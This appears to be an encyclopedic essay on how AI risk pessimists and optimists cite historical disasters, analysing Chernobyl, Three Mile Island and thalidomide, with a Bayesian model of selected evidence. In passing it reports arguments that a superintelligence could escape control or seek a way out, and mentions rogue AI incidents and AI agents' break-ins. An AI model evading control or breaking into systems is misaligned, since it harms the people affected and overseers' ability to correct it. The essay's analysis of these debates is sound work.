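# Selective citation of historical disasters by AI risk pessimists

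## The charge of selective citation and why selection matters

Selective citation is the practice of choosing historical examples because of how they turned out, and leaving out comparable ones that turned out differently. In the debate over advanced artificial intelligence, each side accuses the other of it. AI risk pessimists, who think catastrophe from advanced AI is likely enough to justify strong restrictions now, point to disasters such as Chernobyl, thalidomide and the financial crisis of 2008. AI risk optimists, who think such a catastrophe is unlikely or that ordinary means will prevent it, point to technologies that people once feared and now use routinely. Most of the examples on both sides are true, but the sides dispute how much such examples can establish when the people choosing them knew how each one ended.

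### The optimists' list

Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist whose firm backs many AI start-ups. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) claimed that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, which he defined as a social contagion that convinces people the technology will destroy the world, society, or both. He gave electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet as examples.

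Andreessen sent his readers for evidence to the Pessimists Archive, a website whose stated purpose is to archive "the history of technophobia and moral panics". A fear that came true would not normally count as either, so the site's purpose tends to exclude such fears. Its newsletter prints endorsements from the psychologist Steven Pinker and from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who wondered whether today's statements about human extinction would one day feature there too. One issue of the newsletter argues from a single example that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, will prove as wrong as Paul Ehrlich, who forecast mass famine in *The Population Bomb*.

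In the essay on his firm's site, a16z, Andreessen conceded that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a moral panic does not by itself show there is nothing to worry about. The essayist Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay line by line, noted at this sentence that Andreessen had named the technologies he approves of but had not listed the ones that went badly. Jacobs also asked whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a new technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive.

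Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, makes a similar argument. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, on whether AI poses an existential threat, he recalled that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. He has since kept to this view, and TVN24's *"Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja*, a Polish report drawing on Axios, quotes him denying any qualitative difference between earlier technological revolutions and this one. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, covered that position and his view of recent incidents with rogue AI systems. The wider debate continued in November 2026, when Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, wrote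 about the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

### Survivorship bias and its mirror image

Survivorship bias means judging a whole group from the members that passed a filter. Suppose a doctor assesses a treatment only on patients who lived long enough to receive it. The treatment will look better than it is, because the frailest patients died before they could be counted.

Critics of the optimists think something similar has happened to the list of feared technologies. Put as a syllogism, the optimists' argument is this:

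1. People usually overestimate the risks of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. So people are probably overestimating the risks of AI.

Premise 1 is supported by a list of examples: fire, writing, printing, trains and computers. But a technology makes the list only if it turned out well enough for the old fears to look foolish. People who warned against mass travel by airship were right, and airships never appear among the examples. The pesticides and food additives that proved harmful don't appear either. The list therefore supports only a narrower premise, that people overestimate the risks of technologies *that turned out to be safe*. That is close to true by definition, and applying it to AI requires already knowing that AI will turn out safe, which is the point at issue.

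An optimist could reply that the sample is only slightly skewed, because most technologies really are safe. That may be true, but showing it would take a count of safe and unsafe technologies, not just a list of mistaken fears. The claim also fits poorly with the existence of drug regulators and aviation authorities, which would have had little to do if most new products had been safe from the start.

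The other reply is better, and LeCun gave a version of it to The Hub, a Canadian outlet that interviewed the four debaters before the debate. He said that making AI safe resembles making turbojets safe. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to build a safe turbojet, because turbojets did not yet exist, and engineers later spent enormous resources making them reliable. On this view, people made trains and aircraft safe by repeated correction, and the list is a record of that process working. LeCun also cited cases where correction was not enough. In the 1950s engineers seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, but the projects stopped because they were too dangerous. His examples are therefore less filtered than the syllogism suggests.

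The objection from survivorship bias shifts the argument to a question about AI itself, though it does not refute this reply. Correction by trial and error works only if people survive the errors and notice them in time. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually, through systems well short of human intelligence, with people free to stop if the work proves dangerous. Pessimists think a sufficiently capable system could do irreversible harm before anyone corrected it. Historical examples such as trains cannot settle which view is right.

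The corresponding charge against the pessimists has the same structure. Their premise would be that people usually underestimate the risks of new technologies, and their support would be a list of disasters. Such a list leaves out quiet successes and false alarms. Quiet successes are real hazards that people controlled well enough to prevent a famous disaster. False alarms are warnings of serious harm that, as later evidence shows, was not coming even without countermeasures. The list therefore supports only the claim that people underestimated the risks of technologies that ended in disaster, and applying that claim to AI would require already knowing that AI will end in disaster.

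Advocates can cite disasters selectively without being dishonest. A reactor explosion leads to inquiries, books and a television series, while forty years of uneventful operation are recorded in maintenance logs. People looking for an example from memory therefore tend to recall the explosion, so the examples that come to mind are skewed before an advocate chooses among them.

It is harder to establish how one-sided pessimists are in practice, because critics who make the charge usually don't count the examples pessimists cite. Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, who argued for the motion in Toronto, both did more than list catastrophes. Tegmark, an MIT physicist, told The Hub about dangerous medicines and tobacco companies that asked for trust. In the same interview, he praised biologists for averting dangers by getting biological weapons banned in the 1970s and declining to clone human beings.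 Bengio cited the decades of slow response to climate change as a reason to start early.

Published criticism of pessimists' comparisons often concerns whether they fit, not how they were selected. *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticizes the one-sentence 2023 statement in which leading researchers placed extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The paper argues that AI is a valuable tool, not a virus, that it is not primarily a military technology, and that a more accurate comparison would have been climate change, where risks build up over decades and institutions adjust gradually. This is close to the charge of selective citation, because on this view the signatories passed over a more reassuring comparison. But the criticism covers only two analogies and does not show that anyone picked disasters out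 of the historical record.

### Three uses of a historical example

Whether selection matters depends on what the example is for.

An existence proof is an example used only to show that something can happen, so it isn't weakened by being selected. If someone claims that a licensed medicine could never injure thousands of people, one counterexample refutes the claim, even if an opponent spent a month looking for it. But as Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and takes the risks of AI seriously, points out, existence proofs refute only people who are absolutely certain, and few people in this debate are. You can know that somebody won the lottery last month and still be very confident that you won't win.

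A mechanism example shows how a failure comes about, so that readers can ask whether the same conditions hold elsewhere. Tegmark's remark about medicines is one example. Companies promised to police themselves, some of their products killed people, and policymakers lost patience. Optimists use mechanism examples too, such as LeCun's turbojet, which had a good outcome. Andreessen cites the banking reforms that followed 2008 to argue that incumbents capture regulation. By his account, reformers wanted a law to curb banks that were "too big to fail", but it left the same banks much larger.

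Selection only partly weakens a mechanism example, which is a case cited to show how a failure happened. The account of the failure can be accurate however the speaker found it, but selection hides how often the same conditions were present and nothing went wrong. If ten industries regulated themselves and one killed its customers, self-regulation is still part of the explanation for that case, but it is clearly not enough to produce the result on its own. Anyone who uses a mechanism example should therefore look for cases with the same conditions and a different outcome.

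The third use of a historical disaster is as a member of a reference class, the set of past cases to which one compares a new case. The class is used to estimate a base rate, the share of its members that had a given outcome. Choosing cases by their outcome makes this estimate worthless, because the choice determines the rate. Three cases picked because they were disasters give a base rate of 100 per cent, and three scares picked because they came to nothing give a rate of zero. Andreessen makes a base-rate claim when he writes of "every new technology that matters", and a pessimist would make one by saying that dangerous technologies generally escape their makers' control.

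In conversation, people confuse examples of what can happen with evidence of what usually happens. A speaker cites Chernobyl to show that experts can be wrong, and the audience concludes that they usually are. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considers whether optimists tell one story about a foolish fear to remind listeners of all the others they know. But listeners can also remember tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, which people worried about too little. To argue honestly that fears are usually foolish, one would have to show that needless panics outnumber ignored dangers. Alexander thinks this is somewhere between never done and impossible in principle, and he admits that insisting on it would eliminate more than 90 per cent of discourse.

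### How far a chosen example should move anyone

Alexander uses a war to illustrate his main point about selected evidence. Suppose a hundred things, such as tanks, transport ships and good generals, help decide a war between Russia and a roughly matched country. Each side will be ahead on some of them. Somebody then tells you that Russia has very good tanks. If he came across this fact by accident, you should become slightly more confident that Russia will win, since he has in effect checked one of the hundred at random and found Russia ahead. But if he was looking for points in Russia's favour, your view should hardly change, because he was bound to find some.

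Alexander also applied the test to his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who shares his concern about AI, has told how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard saw how to make one. Alexander had liked the story as a warning against overconfidence, but he conceded that it has the same form as the argument he was attacking, which held that AI will be fine because people once worried about coffee and coffee was fine. Both rely on someone having been wrong once about something else. His objection therefore applies to both sides' favourite anecdotes.

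Alexander gives no numbers for this, but a simple model can supply them. Suppose hazards of some general kind end in disaster either 10 per cent of the time (the low hypothesis) or 40 per cent of the time (the high hypothesis). You draw one hazard at random and find that it ended in disaster. That result is four times as probable on the high hypothesis, so the evidence favours the high hypothesis by 4 to 1. If you began by thinking the two equally likely, you should now give the high one a probability of 80 per cent.

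If an advocate chooses the example instead, she looks through *n* hazards and shows you a disaster if there is one. You then learn only that at least one of the *n* hazards ended in disaster. If each does so with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Hazards searched | Chance of finding a disaster, low hypothesis | Chance of finding a disaster, high hypothesis | Odds favouring the high hypothesis |
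|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.784 | about 2.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.994 | about 1.5 to 1 |
| 100 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | about 1 to 1 |

If she can choose from a hundred hazards, she will almost certainly find a disaster whichever hypothesis is true, so her example is worth almost nothing as evidence about the rate. The example keeps most of its value as evidence if she has only three hazards to choose from.

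Selection also weakens the optimist's example, which was weaker evidence to begin with. A single safe case drawn at random favours the low hypothesis by only 1.5 to 1 (0.9 against 0.6), because safe outcomes are common under both hypotheses. If an optimist picks the safe case from three, the ratio falls to about 1.07 to 1.

A longer list helps the pessimist only if the low hypothesis makes a list of that length unlikely. Suppose she produces five disasters from her hundred hazards. Even on the low hypothesis, there is about a 98 per cent chance that at least five were there to be found, so her list is almost no evidence for the high one. On the low hypothesis the chance of twenty or more is only about 0.2 per cent, so a list of twenty would favour the high hypothesis by roughly 500 to 1, even though she went looking for every item on it. An advocate can therefore supply good evidence about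 a rate, provided she also says how many cases she went through.

The model is crude. It treats all hazards as equally comparable with AI and assumes that the advocate has searched all of them, although most people who cite Chernobyl are just repeating what they remember. Its most contestable input is the size of the pool. A pessimist can answer that very few past technologies could have harmed a whole society, so the pool is closer to three than to a hundred, and a chosen disaster is still substantial evidence. That answer is legitimate if the reasons for limiting the pool don't depend on how those technologies turned out. If they do, the pool itself has been selectively chosen.

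Alexander doubts that even a fairly chosen case would mean much, since there is much more direct evidence about whether a given thing is dangerous. For AI, that direct evidence is disputed, which is presumably why people keep returning to history. Nobody seems to have assembled the pool of historical cases they would need. The Effective Altruism Forum contributor marcel2 could find no dataset of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe, and suggested that someone fund one, with a column recording whether several of the people working on the technology thought it was dangerous.

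## Chernobyl and the record of nuclear power

People who argue about AI often cite the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. Some use it to make claims about how a complicated machine gets out of control, and others to make claims about how the public and governments respond afterwards. The fuller record of nuclear power affects these two kinds of claim differently.

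### Who cites Chernobyl, and for what

The most developed comparison with the reactor itself is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Chapter 10 treats control of such a system as an engineering problem and compares it with space probes and nuclear reactors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, explains in his review that the book names the "curses" that made those projects go wrong. It uses the reactor as a mechanism example.

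After signing the open letter that asked for a six-month moratorium, Stuart Russell said in an interview that whoever builds a nuclear plant has to show that it can withstand an earthquake, and that similar rules for AI would prevent a "Chernobyl for AI", though he found it hard to predict what one would look like (Interesting Engineering, *Rise of AI*, 2023). According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he also told an audience in New Delhi that the head of an AI company regarded a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* reports a longer version, in which the executive expected the alternative to be a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. Both versions rest on one unnamed person's remark, so the retelling adds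 no independent evidence.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made a similar prediction to The Guardian in November 2026. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* reports that he had in mind an AI-enabled attack on the power supply or a week-long failure of the financial system. He meant the comparison to Chernobyl to convey scale, and he thought such an event might make governments pay attention. Libero Quotidiano's *Conti correnti bloccati, "verso una Chernobyl dell'Intelligenza artificiale"* adds that he likened the previous summer's break-ins by AI agents to Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979.

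AI executives also fear that a visible tragedy would turn the public against their technology, according to reporting by The Economist relayed in Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*. The same article quotes Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, who said that the Hindenburg disaster destroyed interest in airships and that AI runs a real risk of a similar moment. AI risk pessimists cannot easily cite Wooldridge in support of their case. He had just given the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), titled "This is not the AI we were promised", and RNZ (2026) summarised his concern as a disaster, brought on by commercial pressure, that could derail the industry.

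None of these remarks is a claim about how often technologies fail, so a critic who responds with nuclear power's safety statistics is answering an argument the speakers did not make.

### How the reactor exploded

Unit 4 at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to slow neutrons and ordinary water to carry heat away. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones. In most Western reactors, water both slows the neutrons and carries the heat away, so the chain reaction weakens when the water boils off. In an RBMK, the graphite kept slowing neutrons even when the water boiled, and the water mainly affected the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Steam absorbed fewer than liquid water, so boiling raised the power, which boiled more water. Engineers call this effect a positive void coefficient. Other effects kept it in check at full power, but it dominated at low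 power.

The accident happened during a safety test to find out whether a turbine still spinning after a power cut could drive the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started.

1. On 25 April the operators began to lower the power. The grid controller in Kyiv then asked for electricity, and the reactor stayed at about half power for some nine hours. Xenon-135, a product of fission that absorbs neutrons very strongly, accumulated in the core, because a reactor at reduced power destroys less of it.
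2. Soon after midnight the power fell almost to zero. To overcome the xenon, the operators withdrew most of the control rods, the neutron-absorbing rods that hold the reaction back. They got the reactor up to about 200 megawatts of heat, when the test plan called for at least 700.
3. They started the test at 1:23 a.m. The pumps slowed, less water flowed through the core, more of it boiled, and the power began to climb.
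4. An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The rods had graphite sections at their lower ends, which pushed water out of the bottom of the core as they came in. For the first few seconds, therefore, the shutdown system increased the reaction there.
5. The power surged far beyond the reactor's design limit. The fuel broke up, steam blew the lid off, and graphite burned in the open. As EarthDate's *Chernobyl* notes, the plant had no containment vessel, the massive concrete structure around most other reactors.

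The operators did not know that pressing the shutdown button could be dangerous. Hinderstein (2026), in *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later*, writes that small technical circles had recognised the instability at low power, but that the Soviet authorities suppressed the information and kept it even from the operators. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had revealed the fault in the control rods in 1983. The American Nuclear Society's *Five Things You Probably Didn't Know About Chernobyl* quotes the Soviet energy minister, Anatoli Mayorets, who complained that no one had learned from similar accidents at Leningrad in 1975 and Chernobyl in 1982.

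Investigators revised their view of who was to blame for the Chernobyl accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency's first report, in 1986, relied on the Soviet account and mostly blamed the operators. Its 1992 revision gave more weight to the reactor's design and to the failure of designers, operators and regulators to share what they knew with one another. *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, published by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, still cites serious operator mistakes as well as the flawed design.

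A list of famous disasters leaves out the incidents at Leningrad in 1975 and Ignalina in 1983, as well as decades of safe operation. Omitting the two incidents weakens the pessimist's case, because they show that warning signs were available before Chernobyl and that an organisation can collect such signs for ten years without acting.

### The narrow margin, and what AI shares with it

Yudkowsky and Soares stress how small the gap is between a working reactor and one that destroys itself. Each fission releases neutrons, some of which cause further fissions. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1.

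Fission releases most neutrons at once, but with uranium-235 about 0.65 per cent come out seconds later, from decaying fragments. If *k* is 1.003, the prompt neutrons alone yield only about 0.9965 new fissions per fission (1.003 × 0.9935), so the reaction needs the delayed ones to grow, and its growth takes seconds or minutes. Once *k* passes about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons are enough by themselves. *Nuclear Reactions* (Denker 2021), a set of notes by a self-described non-expert, gives the prompt timescale in this kind of reactor as roughly 100 microseconds. If each generation takes that long, a reactor 1 per cent past the threshold would double its power about every 7 milliseconds, far too fast for control rods.

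*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the book's website, says that a reactor pushed 0.65 per cent further "explodes". That is too strong as a general statement. Universities and hospitals have run TRIGA research reactors since the late 1950s, and operators can deliberately pulse many of them past the prompt threshold. The power rises sharply for a few thousandths of a second, then collapses because the hot fuel damps the reaction. The margin is real, but what happens beyond it depends on whether heat weakens the reaction, as in a TRIGA, or strengthens it, as the boiling water did at Chernobyl.

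The closest parallel to AI is the operators' ignorance, and AI may be the worse case. Adler points out that nuclear scientists know the exact multiplication rate at which a reaction runs away, whereas nobody knows where an AI system becomes immensely dangerous. Declassifying a file would have helped the Chernobyl operators, because somebody else had the knowledge they lacked, but no such file exists for AI. On the podcast Gardels describes, Russell said that people inside the AI companies admit they don't know how to solve the control problem, and are not really working on it because competitors would overtake them.

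The comparison between AI and Chernobyl is weak on secrecy. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* observes that the nuclear industry always minimised its risks, while AI executives talk theirs up, which AlgorithmWatch considers a way to draw attention from present harms. Whatever their motive, executives who say publicly that their industry might wipe out civilisation are not behaving like the Soviet energy ministry, even if Russell is right that they are franker in private.

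Self-amplification is the hardest feature to transfer to AI. Physicists could measure *k*, but nobody has a comparable number for an AI system repeatedly improving its own capabilities, or has shown that this process has a sharp threshold. The text anticipates this objection in a dialogue about people who stack uranium bricks without knowing why the bricks get warm. One character says that scientists can't even agree where the danger starts, and the other replies that this is a reason to stop. The reply is a good one for bricks, because heat that jumps whenever they come together is already a sign of a chain reaction. The two sides disagree about whether present AI systems give a similar sign.

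*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, posted by a lay reader on the forum LessWrong, raises a different doubt. The reviewer listed the difficulties the book describes, including that nobody can safely test a near-superintelligence, reverse a mistake or see inside the system, and found it hard to believe that so many unlikely things would occur together. Chernobyl gives the book some support here. The reactor's unstable design, ignorant operators, faulty shutdown system and missing containment structure also look like an implausible run of bad luck, but several of them had common causes in secrecy and thrift.

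### Chicago Pile-1 and Three Mile Island

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer the charge that they cite only disasters, because they also tell a success story at length. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a university rackets court in the middle of a city. High-school dropouts waiting to be drafted had helped stack its 45,000 graphite blocks. The reactor had no steel vessel or concrete dome. Arthur Compton, the physicist who hosted the project, avoided asking the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse.

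Nothing went wrong in Fermi's experiment. He announced beforehand which withdrawal of the control rod would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off, and he took *k* to 1.0006 and no further. The reaction doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold, before he shut it down. The authors conclude that understanding prevented a disaster, and that inspectors and handbooks could not have replaced that understanding. They concede that Fermi might have been wrong. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert.

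This pairing does much of what an example of a mechanism should do. Both reactors had a self-amplifying reaction and a narrow margin, but their outcomes differed, and the comparison includes a reason for the difference. It also answers the frequency objection, because explaining why one reactor exploded and another didn't is not a claim about how many explode.

Still, their account of Fermi simplifies the event. He had prepared for being wrong. One man stood on the balcony with an axe, ready to cut the rope that held up an emergency rod, and a squad waited above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over it. That morning, an automatic safety rod also dropped into the pile because somebody had set its trigger too low, and Fermi paused the experiment for lunch.

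Three Mile Island is harder to fit to their lesson. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in the Pennsylvania plant's second reactor, and cooling water escaped. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They believed the system held too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where staff at first made the same mistake, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

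The operators at Three Mile Island badly misunderstood their reactor, yet no one is known to have died. The containment building, a conspicuous and expensive structure of the kind regulators know how to require, held nearly all the radioactive material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that the two million people living nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, a fraction of the dose from a chest X-ray. Anyone who cites only Chicago and Chernobyl leaves out the protection that containment provided, and here the omission does change the lesson.

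Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that engineers can calculate how much pressure a concrete dome must withstand, and that molten fuel, unlike a superintelligence, does not look for a way out. The answer may be right, but it rests on claims about superintelligence, for which reactors provide no evidence. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, where commenters discuss this complaint, faults the book for offering parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence, and the complaint is sound on this point. Reactors can make the mechanism Yudkowsky and Soares describe easier to understand, but the evidence that AI has it must come from AI.

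### The operating record

The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years. The industry usually counts three major accidents in that time: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami in 2011. The count excludes military reactors, such as the one that burned at Windscale in England in 1957, and some smaller partial meltdowns.

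Three major accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is one in about 6,700. With somewhat over 400 reactors in operation, that rate would mean one roughly every fifteen years. A 1975 study for the American regulator, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years for the plants of its day. Five cores have melted in about that many reactor-years. The comparison is rough, because Rasmussen did not study Soviet designs and one tsunami caused three of the five melts. Still, a pessimist arguing that engineers underestimate rare failures would have better evidence in these figures than in another description of Chernobyl.

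Our World in Data, a research publication based in Oxford, estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity and coal about 24.6, mostly from air pollution. The nuclear figure includes deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, but it depends on which estimate of Chernobyl's death toll one accepts.

The explosion killed two workers. Wikipedia's *Chernobyl disaster* records that 134 of the 237 workers taken to hospital had acute radiation syndrome, of whom 28 died within months. The UN's scientific committee on radiation also reported about 5,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal, and found no evidence of any other major effect on public health after twenty years. Doctors could attribute these deaths to the accident, but the higher estimates are calculated. Most are made by assuming that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, even at very small doses,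 and multiplying a tiny added risk by a very large population. The results vary mainly with the population used. In 2005 a group of UN agencies called the Chernobyl Forum projected up to 4,000 deaths among the roughly 600,000 people most exposed. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues, who covered the whole of Europe up to 2065, estimated about 16,000 (with an uncertainty range of 6,700 to 38,000). A report for the Greens in the European Parliament gave 30,000 to 60,000 worldwide, and Greenpeace about 93,000. Nobody can check such totals by counting, because ordinary cancers in the same populations are far more numerous.

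The choice of estimate affects the comparison with coal less than one might expect. Nuclear plants have generated on the order of 100,000 terawatt-hours. The table shows each estimate plus about 2,300 deaths for Fukushima, nearly all of which resulted from the evacuation, divided by that total.

| Basis of the Chernobyl estimate | Deaths from Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
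| Attributed deaths only | about 45 | 0.02 |
| Chernobyl Forum | 4,000 | 0.06 |
| Cardis and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.18 |
| Report for the European Greens, upper figure | 60,000 | 0.62 |
| Greenpeace | 93,000 | 0.95 |

Even on Greenpeace's figure, coal kills about 26 times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. Estimates of coal deaths also come from models of small risks to many people, so the method doesn't obviously favour nuclear power.

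However, deaths are an incomplete measure. The World Nuclear Association itself reports that some 350,000 people had to leave their homes. Engelsberg Ideas' *Chernobyl and the price of nuclear hubris*, a critical essay, puts the cost of mitigation at $700 billion, and Hinderstein, who favours nuclear power, says that remediation and compensation have cost nearly a trillion dollars. An average death rate over decades of electricity generation is also a poor guide to the worst future accident, the kind of event that worries AI risk pessimists.

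### The backlash and what it cost

The claims about public reaction need a different check, because the idea that a disaster turns people against a technology also generalises from chosen cases. Italy fits it best. Hinderstein recounts that a 1987 referendum led the country to close its nuclear plants and ban new ones. In Germany, Switzerland and Belgium, support fell sharply after Chernobyl, but phase-outs took hold only after Fukushima.

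The United States fits this pattern poorly. A review of Thomas Wellock's *Safe Enough?*, in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, puts American support for nuclear power at 70 to 80 per cent in the early 1970s and below 40 per cent after Three Mile Island, an accident that hurt almost nobody. Support stabilised in the 1990s and has since stayed at roughly 40 to 60 per cent, despite Chernobyl and Fukushima. American utilities had also been cancelling reactors for several years before Three Mile Island, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast.

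Wooldridge's Hindenburg example has a similar weakness. The German airship burned in New Jersey in May 1937, killing 36 people, though 62 of the 97 on board survived. Two earlier airship accidents killed more people. The British R101 crash killed 48 in 1930, after which Britain gave up its airship programme, and the USS Akron crash killed 73 in 1933. Aeroplanes were about to replace airships on the route anyway, and Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939. The Hindenburg fire ended an industry that was already in trouble, and people remember it partly because newsreel cameras filmed it. AI has no obvious replacement, so a comparable accident might do it much less damage.

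Economists have tried to measure the harm done when a backlash closes reactors. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied the reactors that Germany shut after Fukushima, using hourly data to estimate how other power stations would otherwise have run. Coal plants and imports supplied most of the missing electricity. The researchers put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths due to air pollution, and an earlier version of their paper estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year. In Japan, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that electricity prices rose after the shutdowns, people heated their homes less, and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 such deaths from 2011 to 2014, many more than are usually attributed to radiation from Fukushima. For Chernobyl, Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian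 and Shaoda Wang calculated that the later decline in reactor building led to the loss of about 318 million expected years of life worldwide. This is by far the least certain of the estimates, because it depends on reactors that nobody built and on the assumption that they would have displaced fossil fuels.

These studies bear on the executive's remark to Russell that a Chernobyl would be the best case. The accident did bring about some of what he hopes for. Hinderstein credits it with safety upgrades to the remaining RBMKs and with the creation of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, through which plants review one another. But it also helped persuade governments to give up nuclear power, which was killing far fewer people than the coal that often replaced it. People did not reliably learn its lesson, either. Hinderstein finds some of the same faults behind Fukushima, 25 years later: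 opaque decisions, known safety problems that nobody fixed, weak enforcement, and a belief that a severe accident was impossible.

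## Thalidomide and the record of drug regulation

Thalidomide is a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling in 1957. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children, many of whom had no arms or legs. In debates about AI, people mostly cite it to argue for laws that would require developers to convince an independent agency that a system is safe before they release it. Drug companies in the United States already need this kind of approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

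### Who cites thalidomide, and for what

The proposal for an "FDA for AI" is much more common than the thalidomide example. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists a wide range of people and organisations that want some form of licensing, including Microsoft and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who recommended an FDA-like regime to Congress. Many people interested in the model are not AI risk pessimists. Marcus is best known for arguing that language models are less capable than their makers claim. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024) calls the phrase a blunt metaphor but praises how FDA rules make companies produce information. The institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, complains in its *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has worried too much about future catastrophes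 and too little about harm from current systems.

Nobody has counted how often people cite thalidomide, but clear examples are hard to find outside the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its co-founder, Max Tegmark, cited the drug in a late 2025 debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Ball had objected that a ban would also cover useful systems, however the law defined superintelligence. Tegmark replied that the law need not define it. He said that banning medicines that cause babies to be born without limbs would have been a foolish response to thalidomide, because the next drug might destroy the kidneys instead. He argued that a better law would make the company measure all the side effects and let experts with no money at stake weigh them against the benefits.

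That is a good argument about how to draft a law, and it doesn't depend on how often drugs harm people. But Tegmark got the history badly wrong. In the host's transcript, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he says the drug maimed over a hundred thousand American babies. The usual American count is at least 17, and it is that low because the FDA never approved thalidomide in those years. The true story would have helped him more, since an agency of the kind he wants had kept the drug off the market. In July 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he said more vaguely that companies used to sell thalidomide, that regulation "fixed" the problem, and that it could fix AI the same way.

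His colleague Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist, makes the argument more carefully. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, she describes how the United States refused to approve the drug, but she also spends several paragraphs on how the FDA has hindered medical innovation, so the charge of selective citation fits her poorly.

### How the harm went unnoticed

Grünenthal's animal tests showed that thalidomide caused sleep and that even high doses rarely killed. This made it attractive, because people often died of overdoses of barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time. According to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*, the company was already recommending the drug to pregnant women in its 1956 leaflets. Grünenthal maintains that its testing met the standards of the day. Vargesson (2015) writes in *Thalidomide‐induced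 teratogenesis* that people still dispute what tests the company ran and when it learned of the danger. Mice, the usual test animals, are less sensitive to the drug than rabbits or monkeys.

West Germans could buy thalidomide without a prescription, and only aspirin sold better there. In Britain, a drinks company called Distillers sold it from 1958, and doctors handed out free sample packets. The drug eventually reached 46 countries under various brand names.

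Thalidomide damages an embryo only between about the 20th and the 36th day after fertilisation, so most people who took it saw no such harm. Within those days the harm was common, and estimates of the risk to an exposed embryo generally start at about 20 per cent. At that rate, the records of only 20 such pregnancies would have had a 93 per cent chance of including at least two damaged children, and limb defects of this kind were rare enough for two to cause alarm. Somebody had to keep track of which mothers had taken the drug and look at their babies, but finding the harm did not require an enormous trial.

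West Germany was poorly placed to do this. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* (Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, 2021) describes a country with no effective drug law, a government friendly to industry, and little research into environmental causes of birth defects. The Nazi regime had used compulsory records of disabled people to murder them, so West German officials were reluctant to collect similar statistics.

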